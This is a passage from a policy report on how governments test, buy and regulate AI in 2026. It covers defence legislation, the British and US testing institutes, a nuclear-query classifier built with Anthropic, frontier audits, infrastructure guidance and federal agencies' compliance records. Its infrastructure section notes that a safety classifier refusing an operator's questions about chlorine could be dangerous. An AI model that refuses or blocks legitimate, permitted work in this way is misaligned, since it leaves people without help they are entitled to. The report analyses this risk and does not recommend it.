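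| Target-selection records | Logs that labs use to detect abuse by customers | The 2020 principle of traceability |
| Realistic testing | Testing and red-teaming before release | Directive 3000.09 |
| Incident repository | Monitoring and incident reporting after release | Incident reporting in aviation and computer security |
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | OpenAI's red line against high-stakes automated decisions | A bipartisan proposal in Congress in 2023 |

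The Arms Control Association traces the draft to other bills and mentions no lab. The draft largely follows a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also uses substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) credit Kelly with adding a provision to keep people in charge of lethal force, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

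The labs may still have influenced when Congress acted. About three months after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, members of Congress, most of them Democrats, introduced several bills on military AI within a few weeks of each other. Some of the bills covered both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the subjects of Anthropic's two bans. The dispute plausibly got legislators' attention, but evidence would have to come from a sponsor's explanation or a draft that used Anthropic's wording. The committee's draft permitted autonomous weapons, so it did not adopt Anthropic's position.

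### Rules without testers

The committee's rules would give the operational testing office more work, but the Pentagon proposed at the same time to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Hegseth had already ordered the office in May 2025 to reduce its staff by about half. If both the rules and the budget cut took effect, fewer people would have the time and money to produce the evidence the law required.

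Running more tests lets testers rule out lower error rates. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. That limit is about 1% after 300 clean trials and about 3% after 100. For software that proposes 1,000 targets a day, these limits equal about 10 and 30 mistakes a day.

The armed services run many of the tests, while the office mostly approves their plans and assesses the results, so cutting the office by two-thirds wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of trials by as much. But losing that independent assessment could be worse than losing some trials, because the service that wants a weapon has a reason to choose easy conditions or explain away failures, and the vendor has an even stronger one. Outside testing institutes can help with general models, but few have access to classified weapons or the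 ranges needed to test them.

AI also needs more frequent testing than most military equipment, because a new version of a model may fail in ways the old one did not. Without enough testers, the Pentagon would have to delay updates or install versions that nobody had properly checked. Hegseth's strategy would push officials towards the second option, because it treats slowness as the greater danger.

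Some of the rules would still be useful without a well-funded testing office. Target records and incident reports could help investigators after an accident, and the nuclear ban doesn't depend on performance tests. But the requirement that weapons work reliably against an enemy who adapts would have little practical effect.

### What survived in December

On 8 December 2026 both chambers released new texts of the defence bill, and early accounts disagreed about whether they were final. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) called its text "negotiated language", based on the bill it had reported on 16 June and the one the House had passed on 22 July. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) treated the House text as a finished compromise. But Cole's *Competing defense bills emerge* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had failed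 to agree on a compromise and had introduced different versions. The headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) supports Cole's account. The safest reading is that the chambers had agreed on much of the bill but not all of it, and that neither text was law on 9 December.

The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on procurement and research, contain a few relevant provisions, including requirements for autonomy in uncrewed surface vessels and a pilot programme on automated tools for protecting data in AI systems. Three sections concern testing. The first covers the operational testing office's deputy directors and access to its annual reports, the second covers a test repository and regional test hubs, and the third covers an alternative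 testing route for certain weapons programmes. The test repository is part of the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center and is separate from the Senate committee's repository of AI incidents.

No section heading in those two titles matches the committee's rules on human judgment, target records, incidents or nuclear launch. Negotiators may have dropped those rules or put them elsewhere in the bill. In an earlier draft, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee put its AI proposals in Title XV, which covers cyberspace. The proposals included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, a framework for deploying models quickly, and an update of the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems.

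On 9 December it was therefore unconfirmed whether the Senate committee's framework had survived, and vendors and contracting officers should not treat it as settled. Incident reporting probably had the best chance, because drafts from both chambers included a version of it. The more detailed limits on weapons may have been harder to keep. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found the House friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid, though both wanted more control over Pentagon policy. But Reed, who had co-written the bill behind the framework, was one of the two senators who released the negotiated text.

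A section heading may also give little idea of what the section does. An "update" of the policy on autonomous systems could require stricter human supervision or remove reviews that slow down new weapons. To find out which, readers would need to check whether the section uses "shall" or "may", who can grant a waiver, and whether the Pentagon must report each waiver to Congress.

In the previous year's bill, Congress agreed to create a committee rather than set limits. The compromise text required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (DefenseScoop, 2025). A committee can recommend rules, but commanders don't have to follow them until someone with authority adopts them.

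Outside groups were still pressing for more in the autumn. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged legislators to include strong safeguards in the defense bill. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate October bill that would make the defense secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. This bill is closer to the labs' own practices because it covers models the Pentagon already uses and their suppliers. Its reporting rules could give the Pentagon information that vendors now share only if a contract requires it, but the voluntary guidance would do little to change the Pentagon's bargaining position.

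### International declarations

The Pentagon's principles spread to other governments much more visibly than the labs' rules spread to Congress. In October 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. Five correspond closely to the Pentagon's five, and the sixth is lawfulness. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. All three documents call for "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" and for a way to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. This is one of the clearest cases of norms spreading in military AI, because the three texts share wording, the Pentagon's came first, and the United States had a role in both later ones.

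The declaration also asks governments to conduct legal reviews, train their personnel, test systems throughout their life cycles and have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences. Its first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that countries began endorsing in November 2023 left that out.

The declaration and NATO's principles are not legally binding, and neither gives inspectors a right to examine a weapon. They can still influence purchases, because a defence ministry that has endorsed them can ask an integrator to show how its product meets them. An integrator that sells to several allies may find it cheaper to build a shutdown control and audit log into every version than to make a separate product for each customer.

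Governments have also negotiated texts at a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China supported a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint. The blueprint restored the idea of human control over nuclear weapons that the American declaration had dropped. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

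## Testing bodies and staff who carry norms into government

A rule that requires testing, such as the Senate committee's draft, is useful only if someone in government knows how to test a model. AI labs developed many of the current methods, and governments have learned them by signing access agreements, hiring lab staff and running joint projects. Two civilian institutes, one British and one American, do much of the government testing of general models, while the Pentagon's operational testers check weapons.

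### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, mainly to test advanced models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say it has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The institute cannot force a lab to hand over a model, so it relies on labs to give it access voluntarily.

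In early 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office. The announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The government was so becoming a business partner of a company whose models its institute tests.

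The minister responsible told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected what the institute had always done, and that its work did not focus on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. An agency worried that a model treats some groups unfairly, for example in benefit decisions, will get little help from the institute.

The weakness of voluntary access became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House reversed its position after 17 days (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The request to stop had come from a third party, and no lab had broken an agreement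 or objected to a test result.

The institute's methods also spread through Inspect, its free software for running tests. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, and they can keep using it even if a lab withholds a model from the institute.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, began partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to test their models. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST.

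In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Labs frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful because a model that refuses to write an attack program gives testers little idea of how good the program would have been. The agreements also support testing in classified settings.

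CAISI renegotiated its older partnerships, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that those with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing. Anthropic was therefore still working with the Commerce Department's testers while the Pentagon excluded it as a supply chain risk.

A month later the president gave the leading role to other agencies. His executive order of 2 June, annotated by the think tank Center for a New American Security in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before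 releasing it to other trusted partners. The order covers only cyber risks and forbids turning the scheme into compulsory licensing. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November CAISI was still not publishing and had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now reported informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). The centre also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch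 to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

### Whether test results affect a purchase

Neither institute appears to have a formal say in what the government buys. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose giving the British institute such a role. It would help set requirements for testing firms that work on critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them. This would require a political decision to widen the institute's remit.

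The clearest American link is a memorandum that CAISI signed with GSA in March 2026. CAISI agreed to help GSA design tests for USAi, the platform where federal staff can try models from different companies, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The two agencies also plan to write guidelines for testing before deployment and develop tools for measuring performance afterward. Since GSA presents USAi as a place to explore models before deciding what to buy, a vendor whose model does poorly in these tests could lose a sale. But the announcement doesn't mention a passing score or a requirement to test before buying. GSA suspended Claude on USAi after the president's ban, not after a failed test.

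Published test results can influence buyers even without a formal rule. CAISI had reported serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Senator Ted Budd argued in June that such reports help businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Civilian contracting officers who lack clearance can't use classified benchmarks this way.

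There is better evidence that the government influences the labs. Caleb Withers of CNAS pointed out that developers deciding whether to join the voluntary testing scheme will remember the government's other powers, including the one behind its supply chain designation of Anthropic. A lab that hopes to sell to the government has a reason to volunteer.

### Detecting dangerous nuclear questions

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after US nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic to identify which questions could help someone build a bomb. Neither could easily do this alone, because much of the necessary knowledge is secret and the NNSA, which had that knowledge, didn't have the model or its users' conversations.

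NNSA specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. After a year of tests, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.

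Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations the way a spam filter labels email. To test it without reading customers' chats or exposing secrets, the company generated artificial prompts from NNSA examples, some dangerous and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

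The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. The 3.8% it got wrong were all missed weapons questions, and it missed 5.2% of those questions, so they must have made up about 73% of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a test of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been about weapons and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11.

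Dangerous conversations make up a much smaller share of real traffic than of the test. Suppose users hold 100,000 harmless conversations on nuclear subjects and 20 dangerous ones. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would flag 1,000 harmless conversations and about 19 dangerous ones, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be right. The test can't rule out a rate that high. It produced no false alarms in 81 harmless prompts, but the true rate could still be nearly 4%, by the same rule of thumb that applies to weapons trials. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If the two sets overlapped, the scores would overstate its accuracy.

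Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, where it produced some false alarms. When the Middle East was in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. Another system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but red teams write deliberately alarming prompts, so the result does not show that the classifier would catch a careful weapons-builder who avoids such prompts.

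In this project the government judged what was dangerous, and the lab supplied the means of acting on that judgment. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so a government standard could spread between labs without purchases or regulation. But testing is hard to separate from buying. It is unclear whether the NNSA's stop-work orders after the president's ban interrupted the nuclear work.

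### Audits as a condition of purchase

Government testers mostly examine models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to examine the companies too, and for governments to require such audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

An auditor would check a lab's claims about four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. The audit would compare the lab's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. It would also cover models the lab uses only internally and how the lab makes safety decisions. Auditors would need confidential access to sources such as training processes, governance records and staff.

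The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mostly concerns particular systems | The best of current practice; the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
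| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A contract that asked only for "an independent audit" would let the vendor choose the cheapest level. The buyer would have to specify the level and say when the audit expires, since Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes.

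Purchasing is only one of the paper's eight recommendations, and most of the others cover things a contracting officer can't create by adding a clause. Because there are too few qualified auditors, the paper proposes an accreditation programme. It also proposes an official body to oversee auditors, like the one that supervises the accountants of US public companies. Researchers need legal protection, and the two higher levels need technical work. Without these measures, a purchase condition could produce what the paper calls a "checkbox exercise", in which vendors pick lenient auditors and agencies simply file the reports.

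Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test or insure AI and could benefit from such a rule. Even so, audits have an advantage over usage limits in a military sale, because they check whether the lab's claims are true without restricting what the customer does. The Pentagon could therefore require an audit without giving up "any lawful use".

### People who moved between labs and government

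Staff moves from AI labs to the testing institutes are well documented. According to Britain's AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Paul Christiano, whom the US institute named head of AI safety in 2024, is the most direct link between the labs' norms and a government tester. Before that, he worked at OpenAI, then founded the organisation whose evaluation team became METR, the group Anthropic credited with the idea of a frontier safety framework. He was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. It is reasonable to infer that he brought METR's approach to dangerous capabilities with him, but confirming this would require a government test that cites or copies an earlier METR test.

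Experience at a lab can also disqualify someone. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but replaced him within days. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor was Chris Fall, a science official in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

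Officials have also moved from government to the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025. The move looks awkward because her institute had made a testing agreement with the company, though it made one with OpenAI at the same time. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at President Biden's National Security Council, joined Anthropic to lead its national security policy, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, became an adviser to the company.

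Their influence on Anthropic's rules is mostly inferred. The sentence that lets Anthropic tailor its limits for governments dates from June 2024, when all three were still officials, so they did not write it as employees. They could have influenced the two red lines or the Pentagon talks, but their part in either is not publicly documented. Anthropic has also recruited Republicans, including a policy official from Trump's first term who joined its board (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*).

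In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, to get their technical advice. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. No rule on military AI is publicly traceable to any of them. The commissions also did not prompt OpenAI and Meta to loosen their policies on military use, because OpenAI had deleted its ban 17 months earlier and Meta had exempted US agencies from its own seven months earlier. The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI that summer resembled those with Anthropic, Google and xAI, which had no one in the unit. Sankar's position still carries an obvious conflict of interest, because his company sells targeting software to the military.

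### Expertise and the charge of capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences its overseers so much that they serve its interests. Governments take that risk with AI because they need the labs' knowledge and can't easily pay for it. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The British institute has attracted good technical staff while paying less than the private sector. The nuclear project is the best evidence that cooperation can produce something useful that neither side had before.

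The best evidence of capture comes from the June executive order. An earlier draft, which leading labs reviewed, gave the government 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials complained that this was too long. Trump withdrew the draft, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks warned him about burdensome regulation, and the final order allows 30 days. The White House finished the detailed testing framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The AI Now Institute reported that the participating companies could see the framework they would be tested under, though the public could not.

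Other events of 2026 fit political control better than capture by industry. The White House, not a lab, interrupted the British tests, and administration officials stopped CAISI's reports. OpenAI asked for more money and support for CAISI, though a company may also prefer a friendly federal tester to a strict regulator. Some people think working closer to the White House could bring the centre more funding. Critics told the Associated Press that closer ties could also lead officials to soften or bury findings, to please the industry or for political reasons.

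Former lab employees are therefore only one threat to a tester's independence, and rules about hiring would solve only part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving between labs and audit firms in either direction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres such as MITRE's carry out the assessments, since they have staff with security clearances and don't depend on developers' money. But the Pentagon, the labs' most powerful customer, would choose the centres and already pays for much of their work, so they would not be independent of it.

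## Applying the norms to public services and critical infrastructure

A lab tests a general model without knowing where its customers will use it. A wrong answer about pension rules may do little harm to a curious reader, but the same answer in a benefits office could cost someone a month's income. Public bodies and infrastructure operators therefore have to adapt the labs' norms before those norms are much use to them.

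Harm often comes from the whole system rather than the model. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to check claims against a database that still contains last year's income limits. The office will reject people who qualify, even if the lab correctly reports in its system card that the model reads documents well. A useful test would have to include the database and the caseworker as well as the model.

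The organisation that runs the system usually didn't train the model. A lab doesn't know how a hospital sets its alarms, and the hospital can't see how the lab trained the model. Each may assume the other has checked for a particular failure.

Refusals are also riskier in these settings. A public chatbot usually does little damage by refusing a doubtful request. But many water plants disinfect with chlorine, which armies used as a chemical weapon in the First World War, and a classifier that blocks questions about chlorine gas may be sensible for the public but dangerous for an operator dealing with a leak. An outage could also leave the operator without an answer. Infrastructure therefore needs a rule, mostly unnecessary for chatbots, that staff must be able to carry on safely when the model doesn't answer.

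### Guidance for infrastructure operators

The US Department of Homeland Security published a framework for AI in critical infrastructure in November 2024. The framework covers sixteen sectors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure*. Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) explains that it divides duties among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. The department wrote the framework with its AI Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee whose members included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Sundar Pichai.

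In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published narrower guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals.

| Who | Homeland Security framework, 2024 | Joint guidance, 2025 |
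|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Test for dangerous capabilities, bias and failures; support independent assessment of higher-risk models | Tell customers about signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action |
| Cloud companies | Vet suppliers, protect data centres, watch for suspicious activity | Document who is responsible for which part of AI security |
| Makers of industrial equipment | No separate role | Disclose AI features and where the models run; let operators switch features off |
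| Operators | Protect customer data, tell the public how they use AI, share performance results with developers | Ask whether they need AI at all, test it away from the live plant, keep people involved and be able to run without it |

The joint guidance has the firmest rule in either document. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because a model can invent a plausible but false answer. Amodei made a similar argument about reliability when he refused to supply models for fully autonomous weapons. The agencies expect simpler predictive models to run close to the machinery, for example to spot a failing motor. They expect language models to stay mostly on business networks, where they might analyse data exported from the plant.

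The labs clearly influenced the 2024 framework. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the framework builds on the White House Voluntary Commitments, promises on testing and security that leading labs made in 2023. Heads of several of those labs then sat on the board.

The 2025 guidance has different origins. Its acknowledgements list BP, Cisco, four security companies and Australian infrastructure operators, but no AI lab. It recommends AI red-teaming but focuses on backup controls, safe operating limits and manual skills, which industrial engineers cared about long before language models existed. Both documents have the weakness of being voluntary.

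The 2024 framework soon lost much of its political support. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, one of the policies the framework built on, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. The same month, Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees, which appears to have included the AI board. The department had intended to keep updating the framework, as WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) told water utilities, but the obvious group to revise it was gone. Rescinding the order did not cancel the framework, so a utility can still use it as a checklist.

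The joint guidance is newer and more practical, but operators don't have to report whether they follow it. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, also sent it to its members and warned in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems. This shows that the guidance reached the sector, but not whether any plant changed its practice.

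### A water utility buys an AI assistant

Suppose a utility that serves 60,000 people wants an assistant that warns of failing pumps and answers operators' questions. An integrator offers a product that combines a predictive model, which reads sensor data, with a lab's language model, which explains the warnings. GSA's clause covers only federal purchases, so the utility has to write its own protections into the contract.

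A water utility should first decide what its AI assistant may not do. CISA and its partners recommend pushing data out of the plant network so that the AI has no permanent access to it. The assistant would receive copies of the sensor readings but could not send commands. The existing controllers would keep setting the chlorine dose within fixed limits, and an operator would decide whether to stop a pump.

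The lab's documents can answer some of the utility's remaining questions, but not the ones about its own plant.

| Question | What to request | What to test at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Are its answers reliable? | The system card for the exact model version, and the integrator's tests of the finished product | Replay old equipment faults without telling the assistant what happened next |
| Will it refuse legitimate work? | The lab's usage policy and a list of any filters the integrator added | Ask routine and emergency questions about chlorine, pressure and contamination |
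| Could an attacker use it to reach the plant? | A list of software components, and where each model runs | Try to send a command from the assistant to a controller on a test network |
| What happens after an update? | Notice periods, retirement dates and the right to delay an update | Repeat the same tests before accepting the new version |
| What happens in an outage? | Which functions work without the internet | Disconnect the assistant during a normal shift |

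Much of a typical system card would be of little use to the utility. A lab's tests of whether its model can help with biological weapons are almost no guide to whether it can interpret a vibration reading from a 20-year-old pump. The version number, the known failures and the notice terms matter more. The utility should also ask for the data policy, since it may not want a vendor to train models on readings that reveal how the plant works.

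False alarms should be tested separately. Suppose the product checks 400 machines once a day, and two of them develop a real fault in a typical month. With a false alarm rate of 1%, operators would get about 120 false warnings a month. Even if the product caught both real faults, fewer than one warning in 60 would be correct, and tired staff might start ignoring them. A rate of 0.1% would mean about 12 false warnings a month, which a small team could probably investigate.

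About 3,000 clean checks would support a rate that low, by the rule of thumb used earlier for weapons trials, and the plant would produce that many in eight days. But repeated readings from the same machines aren't independent, and a pump that behaves well in April may behave differently in a July heatwave. A trial lasting several seasons would be much more convincing.

The utility also needs a plan for running without the model. The plan should name the person who can switch the assistant off and the conditions for doing so, such as late answers or a warning that contradicts an independent sensor. Operators could work one shift a month without it, using printed procedures and their own inspections. This takes time, but CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

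If the drill works, losing the assistant would mean the utility misses some early warnings but can still supply water. If it fails, the utility has a good reason not to buy the product yet. A small utility may not be able to afford all these tests alone, but several utilities with similar equipment could share the questions and results, then each repeat the tests that depend on its own plant.

### Minimum practices for federal agencies

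Federal agencies have firmer rules than utilities do. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the memorandum known as M-25-21, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health or critical infrastructure. The memorandum lists many uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including judging eligibility for benefits, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects. It does not cover AI in national security systems.

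Agencies must test such a system before using it and monitor it afterwards, as labs do with their models. They must complete an impact assessment, train the system's operators, provide suitable human oversight, and collect feedback from users and the public. Where appropriate, they must also give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The duty to hear appeals reflects how governments treat citizens more than it reflects labs' usage policies.

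The impact assessment is more demanding than a system card. An agency has to compare the AI with its existing process, describe the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and get a review from someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. An official then signs to accept the risk, so investigators know whom to start with if something goes wrong.

An agency that can't inspect the model must find another way to test it. Vought suggests querying the service and studying its outputs, or giving test data to the vendor and getting the results back. Querying the service is safer, because a vendor that receives the test data could tune its product to pass.

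Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the practices or safely stop using the AI. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them and, where possible, participation is voluntary. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit after an untested system makes a mistake would need another law to challenge the decision.

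The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies a lot of discretion. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a claim and a caseworker confirms it after 20 seconds. The agency might say that the caseworker's judgment was the principal basis for the decision. Vought's memorandum addresses part of this argument by allowing a high-impact finding whether or not a person oversees the decision, but each agency still makes the finding about its own systems.

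### Agencies' record at the deadline

When the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs gave the most substantial answer. It had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including help with reviewing colonoscopies, and had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped everything that fell short, though it listed only one high-impact use.

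Some agencies' claims of compliance did not match their own records. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that staff were still developing the monitoring and had not finished the independent review. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the minimum practices. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. The new classifications may well be correct, since an office assistant is not necessarily the main basis for any decision. But the agencies made these changes around the deadline, when a lower classification also reduced their work.

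The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories by then. Several of them use AI where mistakes can be very serious. For example, Homeland Security's Mobile Fortify app lets agents photograph people and check their identity against a database. A government shutdown had disrupted the department's work, but agencies had known about the date for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT pointed out that similar practices dated back to a Biden administration memorandum of March 2024.

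Homeland Security finally published its updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing sections but deleted others. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities without giving a reason, and erased safeguard information it had already published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate tracking tool back to pilot status, although it had been in operation since September 2025. Pilot status could exempt the tool from the minimum practices if it met the other conditions for a pilot.

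The department also made some changes that could protect people. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. It is unclear whether ICE did so because of OMB's rules or because the score had stopped being useful. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, but declared an appeal process "not applicable". Tom Bowman of CDT objected that the tool could lead officials to detain someone or stop them from travelling.

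The Agriculture Department's inspector general found similar problems there, concluding that officials had put AI adoption ahead of cybersecurity and governance (USDA OIG, 2026). The department had missed the April deadline and an earlier one for a policy on generative AI, according to FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. The department listed about 84 uses of AI but relied on its offices to report them once a year, which the inspector general warned could create "a false sense of security".

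Agencies have therefore widely adopted OMB's practices in writing but follow them unevenly, and enforcement is weaker still. M-25-21 required agencies to stop using any system that missed the deadline, but Homeland Security kept more than 50 high-impact uses in various stages of deployment while many of their safeguard sections stayed blank until July. The inventories let outsiders find these gaps, but a completed field shows only that someone described a test, which doesn't establish the test's quality.

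### Britain's agreements with three labs

In 2025, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed memoranda of understanding with three labs. It signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December. All three cover public services and research with the AI Security Institute.

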